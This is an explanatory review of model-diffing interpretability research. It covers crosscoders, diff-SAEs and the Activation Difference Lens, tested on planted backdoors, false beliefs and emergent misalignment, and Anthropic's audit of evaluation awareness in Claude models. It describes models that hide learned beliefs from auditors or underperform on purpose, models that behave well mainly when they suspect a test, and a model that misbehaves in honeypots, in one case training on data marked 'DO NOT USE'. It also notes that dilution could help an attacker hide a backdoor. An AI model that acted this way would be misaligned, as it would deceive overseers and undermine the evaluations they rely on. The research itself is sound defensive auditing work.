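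Steering was essential to the selection. The toxic persona latent had only the tenth-largest increase. None of the nine latents ahead of it made the final list of ten, and the lowest-placed latent on that list ranked 573rd. Wang and colleagues could choose between the latents because they already knew which behaviour to look for and had a way to score it. They also tried ranking the latents using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so an auditor who read all 100 descriptions might have noticed them. Wang and colleagues don't know how to do the steering step for a behaviour that nobody has identified.

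Other researchers have reproduced the main result on open models. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using SAEs they had trained on the instruction-tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, added a control by fine-tuning four open models on harmful advice and on sound advice from the same field, then comparing the results. This comparison should cancel out changes that come from training on text from that field, such as medicine.

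Even so, most of the 200 latents that rose most had nothing to do with alignment and represented things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers read the descriptions and chose about 30 promising latents per model. Steering with 20% of these caused misalignment. How far a latent's activation had risen did not predict how well steering with it produced misalignment. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with the chosen latents produced misaligned answers 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.06% for random latents from the same top 200. Reading the descriptions therefore helped a great deal, but Vetter and colleagues knew to look for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation.

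OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) have since turned to attribution as well, using it in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to trace misaligned answers to latents.

### Why didn't the base-SAE work on chat tuning?

Inspired by OpenAI's result, the Gemma team applied Latent Scaling to a base-SAE, using latent activations computed from the chat model. The latents that looked chat-specific were not interpretable. The team lists five possible reasons:

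- Gemma's template tokens may distort the activation patterns.
- The method may need OpenAI's steering step.
- The base and chat models may differ too much.
- The base-SAE may have been too small or insufficiently trained.
- Its training text included chats, while OpenAI's was pretraining text only.

The team did not test these explanations separately, but other studies provide evidence on some of them. Wang and Vetter's results make the missing steering step a strong candidate, since most of the latents that rose in their models were irrelevant too. The step is hard to add for chat tuning, which changes many behaviours at once, so there is no single score for ranking latents.

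The size of the change probably also matters. OpenAI also used a base model's dictionary on chat models, so chat tuning doesn't make such a dictionary useless. But both models it compared had been chat-tuned, so any distortion this caused was present in both and largely cancelled. On Gemma, chat tuning was itself the difference being studied. Wang and colleagues expected a standard SAE to work because their fine-tuning was brief, and suggested that longer post-training might require crosscoders.

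*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that even a short fine-tune can change a fixed dictionary's output much more than it changes the model's activations. Chopra trained Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with at most 2,000 examples each, and compared its activations before and after. The "base" model had already been instruction-tuned. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations stayed at 0.96 or above in every layer tested. When Chopra passed the same activations through an unchanged SAE, the similarity between the latent activations was much lower. After training on logical inference, it was 0.87 at layer 7, 0.83 at layer 13 and 0.56 at layer 22.

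The raw similarity of 0.96 could occur even if fine-tuning changed the activations substantially. Suppose every activation contains the same constant vector of length 10, plus a part of length 2 that depends on the text and is at right angles to it. If fine-tuning replaced the text-dependent part with an unrelated one, the cosine similarity would still be $100/104 \approx 0.96$. However, the SAE may exaggerate the change, because its latents switch off below a threshold and a tiny shift can push one below it. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change would show how much of the drop comes from this threshold, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

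Many of the latents that switched on or off were unrelated to the task. After training on logical inference, the largest group at layer 22 was latents for computer code, which made up four of the ten examined. The sample is small because Chopra examined only a short list for each main direction of change. If training on a few thousand examples can disturb unrelated latents, full chat tuning could easily make the meaningful changes hard to find in a base-SAE's output.

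### A backdoor in a small model

In May 2026, Kumar compared the crosscoder and the diff-SAE on a behavior change that was known in advance. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, on 5,000 examples to write safe database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and queries open to attack when the year is 2024. One version changed all the model's weights, and another used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the existing weights.

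Kumar then looked for a single latent that picked out the trigger. The evaluation set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. A latent counted as active on a sample if its activation was above its own 95th percentile. The *Backdoor Isolation Score* combines precision $P$ (the share of active samples that contain the trigger), recall $R$ (the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active) and the false positive rate:

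$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 in both versions of the model. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 with LoRA and 0 with full fine-tuning.

A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the highest possible. The threshold lets a latent be active on only 5% of the samples, or 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, so that $P = 1$ and there are no false positives, recall is only $125/500 = 0.25$, and the score is

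$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1.25} = 0.40$$

So the diff-SAE separated the trigger as well as this test could measure, but the test can't rank methods that reach its maximum score. Kumar concludes that 3,840 latents work as well as 30,720 and that any middle or late layer will do, but these settings may have tied only because nearly all of them reached that maximum. The threshold capped recall at 25%, so that figure doesn't mean the latent misses three quarters of the triggers.

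The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on 125 random samples would include about 25 triggers and score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents should beat that by chance, even if none were related to the backdoor. A best score of 0.01 or 0 therefore suggests a more basic problem in the training or evaluation.

One possible explanation for the gap is insufficient training. Kumar used 250,000 tokens, about eight for each crosscoder latent, while Kissane and colleagues used 400 million for a smaller dictionary. The loss may also have contributed. Kumar used an L1 crosscoder, and the published penalty omits the decoder lengths, which normally prevent training from evading the penalty. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. Even so, the L1 crosscoder scored 0.235, with 62% precision, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model.

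Kumar's explanation for the diff-SAE's success is still plausible. The difference between the models amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, so representing it does little to reduce the error of a method that reconstructs the full activations. But Kumar checked the backdoor itself with only five completions per year, and in the LoRA version two of the five 2023 completions were also unsafe. Kumar also had no control model trained to write safe code for both years, so it is unclear whether the latent represents the backdoor or some other effect of fine-tuning on prompts that mention 2024.

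### What subtraction removes

A diff-SAE can't tell from its input whether a concept is new or merely stronger. Three quite different changes can produce the same difference:

| Strength in base model | Strength in chat model | Difference | Latent Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The diff-SAE would treat all three alike, whereas a good crosscoder would learn base vectors of different lengths for them. Latent Scaling can recover the distinction because it uses the original activations, and the Gemma team used it to decide which diff-SAE latents were chat-specific. However, a concept the base model already had will still look new if the fine-tuned model uses it where the base model did not.

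Weakened concepts are also easy to misread. If chat tuning lowers a concept's strength from 1 to 0.5, the activation difference points away from the concept. The latent for that difference may still be most active on text about the concept, so a reader could conclude that chat tuning had strengthened it. Latent Scaling would give a ratio of 2, which shows that the concept is stronger in the base model.

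A general change in scale, like the larger activations in Gemma's chat model, would cause a different problem for a diff-SAE. If every activation grew by a tenth, the difference would contain every concept in the text at a tenth of its original strength, and the diff-SAE would have to use latents on concepts that had not otherwise changed. A crosscoder can represent the same growth with slightly longer chat vectors. Kassem and colleagues did not compare their Delta-Crosscoder, which also models the difference, with a diff-SAE.

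Subtraction also requires that each entry of the activation has the same role in both models. This is a reasonable assumption for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for two models trained separately, even if their activations have the same number of entries. A crosscoder avoids the problem because it has separate vectors for each model and needs only matching tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken could therefore compare OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Using a diff-SAE on such a pair would first require translating one model's activations into the other's space, and translation errors would appear as differences between the models.

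## Are planted fine-tunes a fair test for real chat tuning?

In 2025, some of the Gemma crosscoder researchers subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the difference over many unrelated texts, without using a dictionary. The average revealed what the training was about for most planted fine-tunes, but showed almost nothing for ordinary chat tuning. Researchers often compare diffing methods on planted fine-tunes, so this contrast raises the question of whether the resulting rankings would hold for chat models.

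### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the *Activation Difference Lens*. They run the model from before the fine-tuning and the model from after it on 10,000 samples of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They record the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens, and average the difference separately for each position $j$:

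$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i} \Big( h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i) \Big)$$

The "before" model is usually already a chat model, as in the Delta-Crosscoder tests. The result is five vectors, computed without training.

The researchers then turn each vector into a list of tokens. The simpler method is the *logit lens*, which treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer and converts it directly into next-token probabilities. *Patchscope* worked better. It uses a prompt that repeats a few words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark, and replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to output a word for whatever the vector represents. The example words can leak into the results, so the researchers use three versions of the prompt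 and keep only tokens that rank high in all three. A language model picks the scale that gives the most coherent set of tokens from 30 candidates.

They also steer with the vectors, adding one at every position while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests. They use the highest strength at which the text still makes sense. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences writes about a "cozy cat coffee".

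### Guessing what 33 models had learned

Minder and colleagues applied the lens to 33 planted fine-tunes, of the same four kinds that Kassem and colleagues later used for crosscoders.

| Planted change | Models | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents about cake baking, a Kansas abortion vote, a drug approval, Roman concrete or a coding convention |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice |
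| Hidden word | 6 | A guessing game with the word "smile", "leaf" or "gold" |
| Preference for cats | 1 | Number sequences |

At the most informative of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of change and the model. But the language model that judged relevance had been given the right answer. For a fairer test, the researchers built a GPT-5 agent and gave it no hint of the fine-tuning's subject. It received the token lists and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing the training objective. A comparison agent had only the unsteered answers and the prompts.

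Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means the agent identified the broad objective, for instance that the training was about baking. For the false facts, higher scores require details, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees. Each agent attempted every model five times, and the figures use its average score.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
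|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens identified the broad objective for all but three of the 33 models. The 1% in the last row is puzzling, because one model out of 33 would be 3%. The paper's claim that the lens makes an agent over 30 times better at specific details seems to depend on that 1%, so it is safer to say that the agent without the lens almost never identified those details.

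The size of the advantage also depends on the agent. A September 2025 post of the same title used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, and reported 97% with the lens and 12% without it. A stronger agent narrowed the gap because it could discover more by prompting alone. Surprisingly, the weaker agent did slightly better with the lens. This may be because its figures come from a single run, while the stronger agent's are averages over five runs, which can fall below 2 even if most of the runs reach it.

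The lens reveals the topic more readily than the planted belief. In early experiments the team mentions in the post's comments, steering the model from before the fine-tuning made it write scientific-looking documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts. An agent could score 2 from such documents without discovering that the fine-tuned model had learned anything untrue.

### Little to read after chat tuning

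The researchers repeated the token and steering measurements on three ordinary pairs of base and chat models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't have the developers' chat data, so they used an open instruction dataset as a stand-in and gave the token grader a general description of chat tuning. They didn't run the agent on these pairs.

The average difference did not do clearly better than the baselines, which for the token lists were each model's average activations alone. The exception was one position in Qwen, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "on this basis" and "under the circumstance". It marked nothing as relevant at the other four positions. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether the phrases were common in Qwen's chat data.

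A null result on three pairs is informative, but the measurements are poorly suited to chat tuning. "Cake" is an obvious sign of training on cakes, but it is hard to think of a token that would so clearly indicate training to be helpful. In the steering test, an unsteered chat model already writes like a chat model, so steering has little room to make its answers more similar to chat data. The lens was also applied only to the opening of web pages, whereas much of what the BatchTopK crosscoder found on Gemma was on the template tokens of conversations. The result therefore shows only that chat tuning leaves no readable mark on unrelated text.

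Fine-tunes of intermediate breadth gave an intermediate result. Minder and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that accepts images. Other researchers had trained these versions to interpret biomedical, food or satellite pictures. The trace was almost absent from the token lists and faint in the steered text. Even so, an agent that had the lens but no prompts clearly beat an agent that had 50 prompts but no lens. The lens agent did worse when it was allowed five prompts. It couldn't send images, so it described pictures in words and asked about them. Both models gave similar replies, and the agent often dropped a correct first guess.

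The planted fine-tunes, by contrast, remained readable even with chat tuning included in the comparison. For the five false facts on two small models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the *base* model instead of the chat model. The difference then has two parts:

$$h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{base}} = \big(h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{chat}}\big) + \big(h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}\big)$$

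The averages add up in the same way, so the lens was now applied to a mixture of the planted change and everything chat tuning had changed. The trace was weaker, but the agent's scores did not differ significantly. Minder and colleagues infer that the planted signal overpowers the traces of chat tuning and is artificially strong compared with the effects of realistic post-training. The narrow training also came last in these models, which may have helped its signal dominate.

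### Why narrow training leaves a constant trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes on every token of any text. Training doesn't discourage this, because none of the documents is about anything else.

One can write the activation difference on a text $x$ as a constant part and a part that depends on the text:

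$$\delta(x) = c + v(x)$$

where $v(x)$ averages to zero over unrelated texts. The lens recovers $c$ and discards $v(x)$. A change that applies only in certain contexts, such as a refusal of harmful requests, is almost entirely in $v(x)$, where the lens can't see it. Chat tuning probably shifts the average too, but its data covers so many subjects that the shift need not point towards words with an obvious meaning.

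This also explains how the same kind of fine-tune can show up clearly in the lens but only faintly in the standard crosscoders that Kassem and colleagues tested. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts every activation by 0.05 along some direction, and that the rest of the difference along that direction varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1. The shift accounts for about 0.25% of the mean squared difference, so representing it barely lowers a dictionary's reconstruction error. But averaging over 10,000 independent texts reduces the standard deviation of the variable part to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so the shift is five times as large as the noise.

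To test the overfitting account, Minder and colleagues removed the trace and measured what happened to the model's predictions. They kept the fine-tuned model's activation except along the direction $\bar\delta$, where they substituted the value from the earlier model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

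In two dimensions, with $\bar\delta$ along the first axis, activations of (1, 2) before fine-tuning and (5, 3) after it would give (1, 3). If the trace is overfitting, this replacement should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

The first prediction held for all three models tested, each with three false facts. The second held for Qwen and Llama, but for Gemma 3 1B the loss on ordinary text rose slightly. The researchers attribute this to a general divergence between Gemma's two versions, because swapping in the earlier model's values along unrelated directions also did more damage in Gemma than in the other models. So the trace helps on the narrow data and, in two of the three models, hurts on ordinary text, as expected from overfitting.

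Some other explanations for the trace had less support. Most of the 33 models had been fine-tuned with LoRA, but changing all the weights produced a slightly stronger trace. In a fully fine-tuned Gemma, the researchers could even read relevant tokens from the model's own average activation without subtracting anything. Blocking the five directions during training reduced the trace only modestly, so the model seems able to store the same bias elsewhere.

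### Mixing in unrelated data

If the trace arises because the training documents all share something, adding documents that lack it should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added 4,000 to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. They also checked how well the model had learned the false facts, using a multiple-choice question, an open question and a comparison between a true and a false account.

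| False-fact documents to web text | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 to 0.1 | The trace weakened considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the baseline |
| 1 to 1 | No agent averaged more than 2 |
| 1 to 2 | Steered text was close to the baseline in all three models, but some relevant tokens remained in Qwen |

Llama also learned the false facts less well, which makes its clean result less impressive, since a model that hasn't fully learned something should be harder to read. The reduction in learning was much smaller for Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the false belief. One of the researchers argues in the comments on the post that mixing is fundamentally different from training less, because a constant bias towards cakes is never the best solution when unrelated text is present from the start, whereas a short run on cakes alone moves towards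 that bias from the first batch.

Mixing unrelated chat data into the bad advice worked less well for emergent misalignment. It weakened the trace, but the lens agent still beat the agent with 50 prompts. The models also remained misaligned, with only small reductions for some datasets, so the misbehaviour does not arise only when all the training data is bad advice.

Other methods may still be able to read a fine-tune that the lens cannot. *Diff Mining* compares the two models' *logits*, the scores they give to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then counts how many lists each token appears in. A word such as "cake" can appear in many lists without ever becoming likely enough for the model to write it.

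On Qwen3 1.7B with the cake facts, this method found more relevant tokens than the lens at every mixture up to 1 to 2, and an agent that saw the tokens scored higher. The comparison covered only one model and one subject, and used the logit lens, which is weaker than Patchscope. Still, it suggests that dilution obscures the planted change more in an average from the middle of the network than in the output. Minder and colleagues had found signs of this in undiluted models, where the token lists became more relevant in later layers and were most relevant in the last.

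Mixing in web text also has its own effects. *Diff Mining* found that pornographic vocabulary had become more likely in many of the diluted models. The web text may have taught the models such words or undone some of the restraint from chat tuning. In either case, a diff that shows this change is correct, although the change has nothing to do with cakes. Fine-tuning a second model on the web text alone would help separate the effects of the web text from those of the cake data.

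### Would a ranking carry over?

The results for the lens and the BatchTopK crosscoder point in opposite directions.

| Method | Planted fine-tunes | Chat tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Broad objective for 30 of 33 models | Little or nothing on three pairs |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | About half of ten models | Many interpretable latents on Gemma 2 2B |

Tests on planted changes alone would favor the lens, which performs far better on them and needs much less compute. But the lens reveals almost nothing about chat tuning, while the crosscoder found latents for false statements, missing information and several aspects of refusal.

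None of these studies ran both methods on both kinds of fine-tuning, so the reversal is an inference from separate experiments, which used different models and, more importantly, different standards of success. On a planted fine-tune, a method succeeds if it leads to the right objective. The objective of chat tuning is already known, so researchers ask instead whether the latents are interpretable and affect behaviour. The crosscoder might look less impressive on chat tuning if there were a list of true changes to compare it with. No one has tested whether an agent given the lens's output for a chat model would notice something that the token grader missed.

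Still, there is a reason to expect such reversals. The lens depends on a constant shift, which narrow training produces but broad training apparently doesn't, at least in readable form. A crosscoder is designed for concepts that are active on only some texts. Many crosscoders also have a constant term for each model, $b^{\text{base}}$ and $b^{\text{chat}}$, which could absorb a constant shift without using a latent. The planted change would then be in the difference between the two constants, and someone reading only the latents would miss it. This may not explain the failures that Kassem and colleagues observed, because their published formulas leave these constants out. But one could check any trained crosscoder that has them by applying the lens to $b^{\text{chat}} - b^{\text{base}}$.

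If a method misses a planted change, it is reasonable to distrust it when looking for unknown changes of the same kind. A BatchTopK crosscoder that misses a false belief about a Kansas vote would probably miss a similar belief hidden in a production model, but what it shows about refusal could still be right. Success on a planted test is just as specific, because the method may have found the belief only through a trace that would be absent if the same documents had been a small part of a varied training set.

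For some purposes, narrow fine-tunes are the real target. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that third parties adapt open models, upload them to public collections and build them into products, and that any of these steps could add a backdoor. Someone comparing such a model with its public original may well be looking at a narrow fine-tune, so the lens's results on planted models are directly relevant. A careful attacker could still use the mixing result to make a backdoor harder to detect.

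### Harder test models

Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about using planted fine-tunes to evaluate diffing, provided that the models become more challenging and realistic. For now, they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to.

Planted models can be hard to audit. *Diff Mining* cites an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly. Another planted model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, has 52 false beliefs about which answers get high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. One is that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. The model's makers then trained it further to conceal these beliefs.

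*Diff Mining* found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs in a single pass over web text. "AI" was among the 100 most-raised tokens at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the beliefs) at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Tokens related to other beliefs were raised on other texts, such as words for colours on multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" on maths problems, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

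This is a much harder test than a model trained only on cakes, but the matches vary in strength. "Hindi" and "population", which the paper links to two of the beliefs, appeared at 7.7% of positions, the same rate as the word "for". Someone with the list of beliefs could recognise these tokens as clues, but an auditor without it would see them among dozens of common words and numbers. A token also shows only the subject of a belief. "Chocolate" would be a reason to ask the model about recipes, but it doesn't show what the model believes about them.

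Other work from 2026 varies how researchers plant the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues use several kinds of backdoor, including a fixed reply, a topic that the model works into otherwise normal answers and a negative view of one person. They add variants designed to evade particular diffing methods, so that a method can't do well just because the test contains the trace it relies on. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing tools across different behaviours and training methods. If the tools' ranking changes with the training method even when the behaviour stays the same, there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold for chat tuning, which is a much larger change.

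## What has diffing shown on released and production models?

Nobody has a list of the true changes in a released or production model to compare a diff with, so researchers have to check each finding in some other way. Published cases vary considerably in how well they do this. The best-documented use by a developer is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used an ordinary SAE rather than a crosscoder. Researchers have since used crosscoders to find political and copyright latents in open chat models, and two simpler methods detected changes in a Gemini update from its answers alone.

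### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and signs of a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers at Anthropic looked inside the model for problems that behavioural tests might miss. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety document published with the model, describes this as, to Anthropic's knowledge, the first such audit of a frontier language model.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from *post-training* (all training after pretraining). They checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. For each of several sets of prompts, they averaged each latent's activation over the tokens and ranked the latents by how much the average had changed. OpenAI's diff of emergent misalignment used much the same method. Because even the early snapshot had some post-training, the researchers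 probably avoided part of the trouble that the Gemma team had with a base-SAE, but their comparison leaves out whatever changed before that snapshot.

Several prompt sets were misalignment tests, which put the model in an invented situation and tempt it to do something wrong, such as blackmailing someone or deleting evidence. On these tests, latents related to fake or artificial content were among those that rose most. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for ranks outside the top ten.

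| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic interprets the first four as signs of *evaluation awareness*, the model's recognition that it is being tested. The honeypot column is the best evidence for this, because the researchers measured those activations only on the prompts. In the other three tests they included the model's responses, so a latent could have become more active because the model had written that the scenario looked like a test. However, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of prompt.

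Two control sets help rule out a general shift. The latents hardly changed on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but the ten with the largest changes mostly represented the format of a conversation and included none of the four.

The selection still involved judgement. The same top-ten lists include latents for word fragments, C# code and colons in data files. An automated system labelled most of the latents, but people wrote the labels for the four selected. The sexual roleplay latent rose as much as some of the four, but the researchers did not include it. It might reflect the same sense of play-acting, or something else.

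The latents that fell most included one for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. The researchers take this as a sign that the model really had become better aligned. They found no latents for deception or secrecy among the changes, but warn that this does not rule deception out.

They also compared the models' outputs, using *logit diff amplification*. This method exaggerates the difference between an old and a new model while generating text:

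$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the score a model gives to a possible next token. Suppose training raised the odds of one token against another from 1:100 to 1:10. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification multiplies the odds by ten again, to 1:1, so a rare behaviour becomes easy to see. When the researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model said more often that the honeypots were tests, and often said so earlier in its response. This method uses no SAE, so the result supports the finding independently of the latents and their labels. The researchers had already seen Sonnet 4.5 mention tests more often as training went on, so the result doesn't show that a diff was needed to notice the trend.

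### What happened when researchers suppressed the latents

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Four were the latents from the diff, and six were other SAE latents found less systematically. The other four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

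In over 80% of 100 honeypots, the model without steering said it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. All 14 steering vectors made it say this less often. Some also produced misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots and usually in 5% or fewer. Ten random SAE latents, applied at the same strength, reduced the talk of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. Eight or nine misaligned cases in 100 are unlikely to be chance when the controls had none, but one or two could be.

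The effect depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Even when steering suppressed its evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some of Sonnet 4.5's better results, but not all. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

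In another 50 conversations, an AI auditor spent several turns trying to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects in this experiment were much larger than those of random latents. This latent had topped two of the diff's lists, so the result is the most direct evidence that the diff found something that affects behaviour.

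What the latent represents is less clear. It also makes words such as "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might make the model less likely to recognise that something in the scenario is wrong, whether or not it suspects a test. One published transcript counts against this, because the model still recognised a problem while the latent was suppressed. It wrote that training a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" violated the stated policy, but trained it anyway. The researchers also say that their vectors may mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, or that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. The results with random latents make general damage less likely but can't rule out a mixture.

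The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Sonnet 4.5 separately and found that it was not especially good at recognising evaluations when asked to. Anthropic therefore suspects that the model already had this ability early in post-training, and that later training made it use the ability more readily. Crosscoder diffing has always had trouble with this distinction between a new concept and a strengthened one.

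### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the SAE diff for Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025, with less clear results. On the blackmail test, a latent for storytelling had the second-largest rise, while latents for refusing manipulative instructions and for an AI acknowledging that it is artificial were among those that fell most. The researchers say the significance of these trends is unclear, but suggest the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as stories or roleplay with little at stake.

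They also tracked a preselected list of latents on transcripts from reinforcement learning and saw no substantial rise in those for evaluation awareness or deception. The two results are compatible because they concern different latents and different text. But if the storytelling latent reflects the same suspicion that a scenario isn't real, tracking only the latents labelled "evaluation awareness" would miss it.

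In the UK institute's tests, an early version of Opus 4.5 without reasoning mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases, against 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at distinguishing tests from real use, so how often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how well it can recognise a test.

Some latents that rose had no obvious meaning. One promoted the words "loyal" and "faithful" but was active on formatting, seemingly random image tokens and parts of the sentence in which Claude introduces itself. A latent for blunt speech also rose substantially, perhaps because of training against sycophancy. Amplifying the changes in Sonnet 4.5 had also made that model blunter, and it sometimes opened by offering "a reality check".

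Anthropic still used diffing in its release process in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "white-box" model diffing, in which researchers examine a model's internals. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a narrower comparison over training, the effect of post-training on "transgressive actions". Evaluation awareness has also persisted. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

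Other tools can now do part of what the Sonnet 4.5 diff did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method examines only one model at a time, so it can show what the model represents but not whether training put it there.

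Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months over a complete account of how networks function (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

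### Political latents in Llama and Qwen

Researchers can diff open models without the developer's help. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this for two pairs of released chat models with different architectures, using the crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from conversations. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they first had to match corresponding stretches of text.

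They also checked that the crosscoder had matched the two models' concepts correctly. They took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found without the crosscoder, and used the shared latents to translate it into Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way.

| Model | Compared with | Latent | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers on censored topics |
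| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Copyright refusal | Refusals of harmless requests | Attempts at material it would otherwise refuse |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | ChatGPT identity | Claims to be ChatGPT | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

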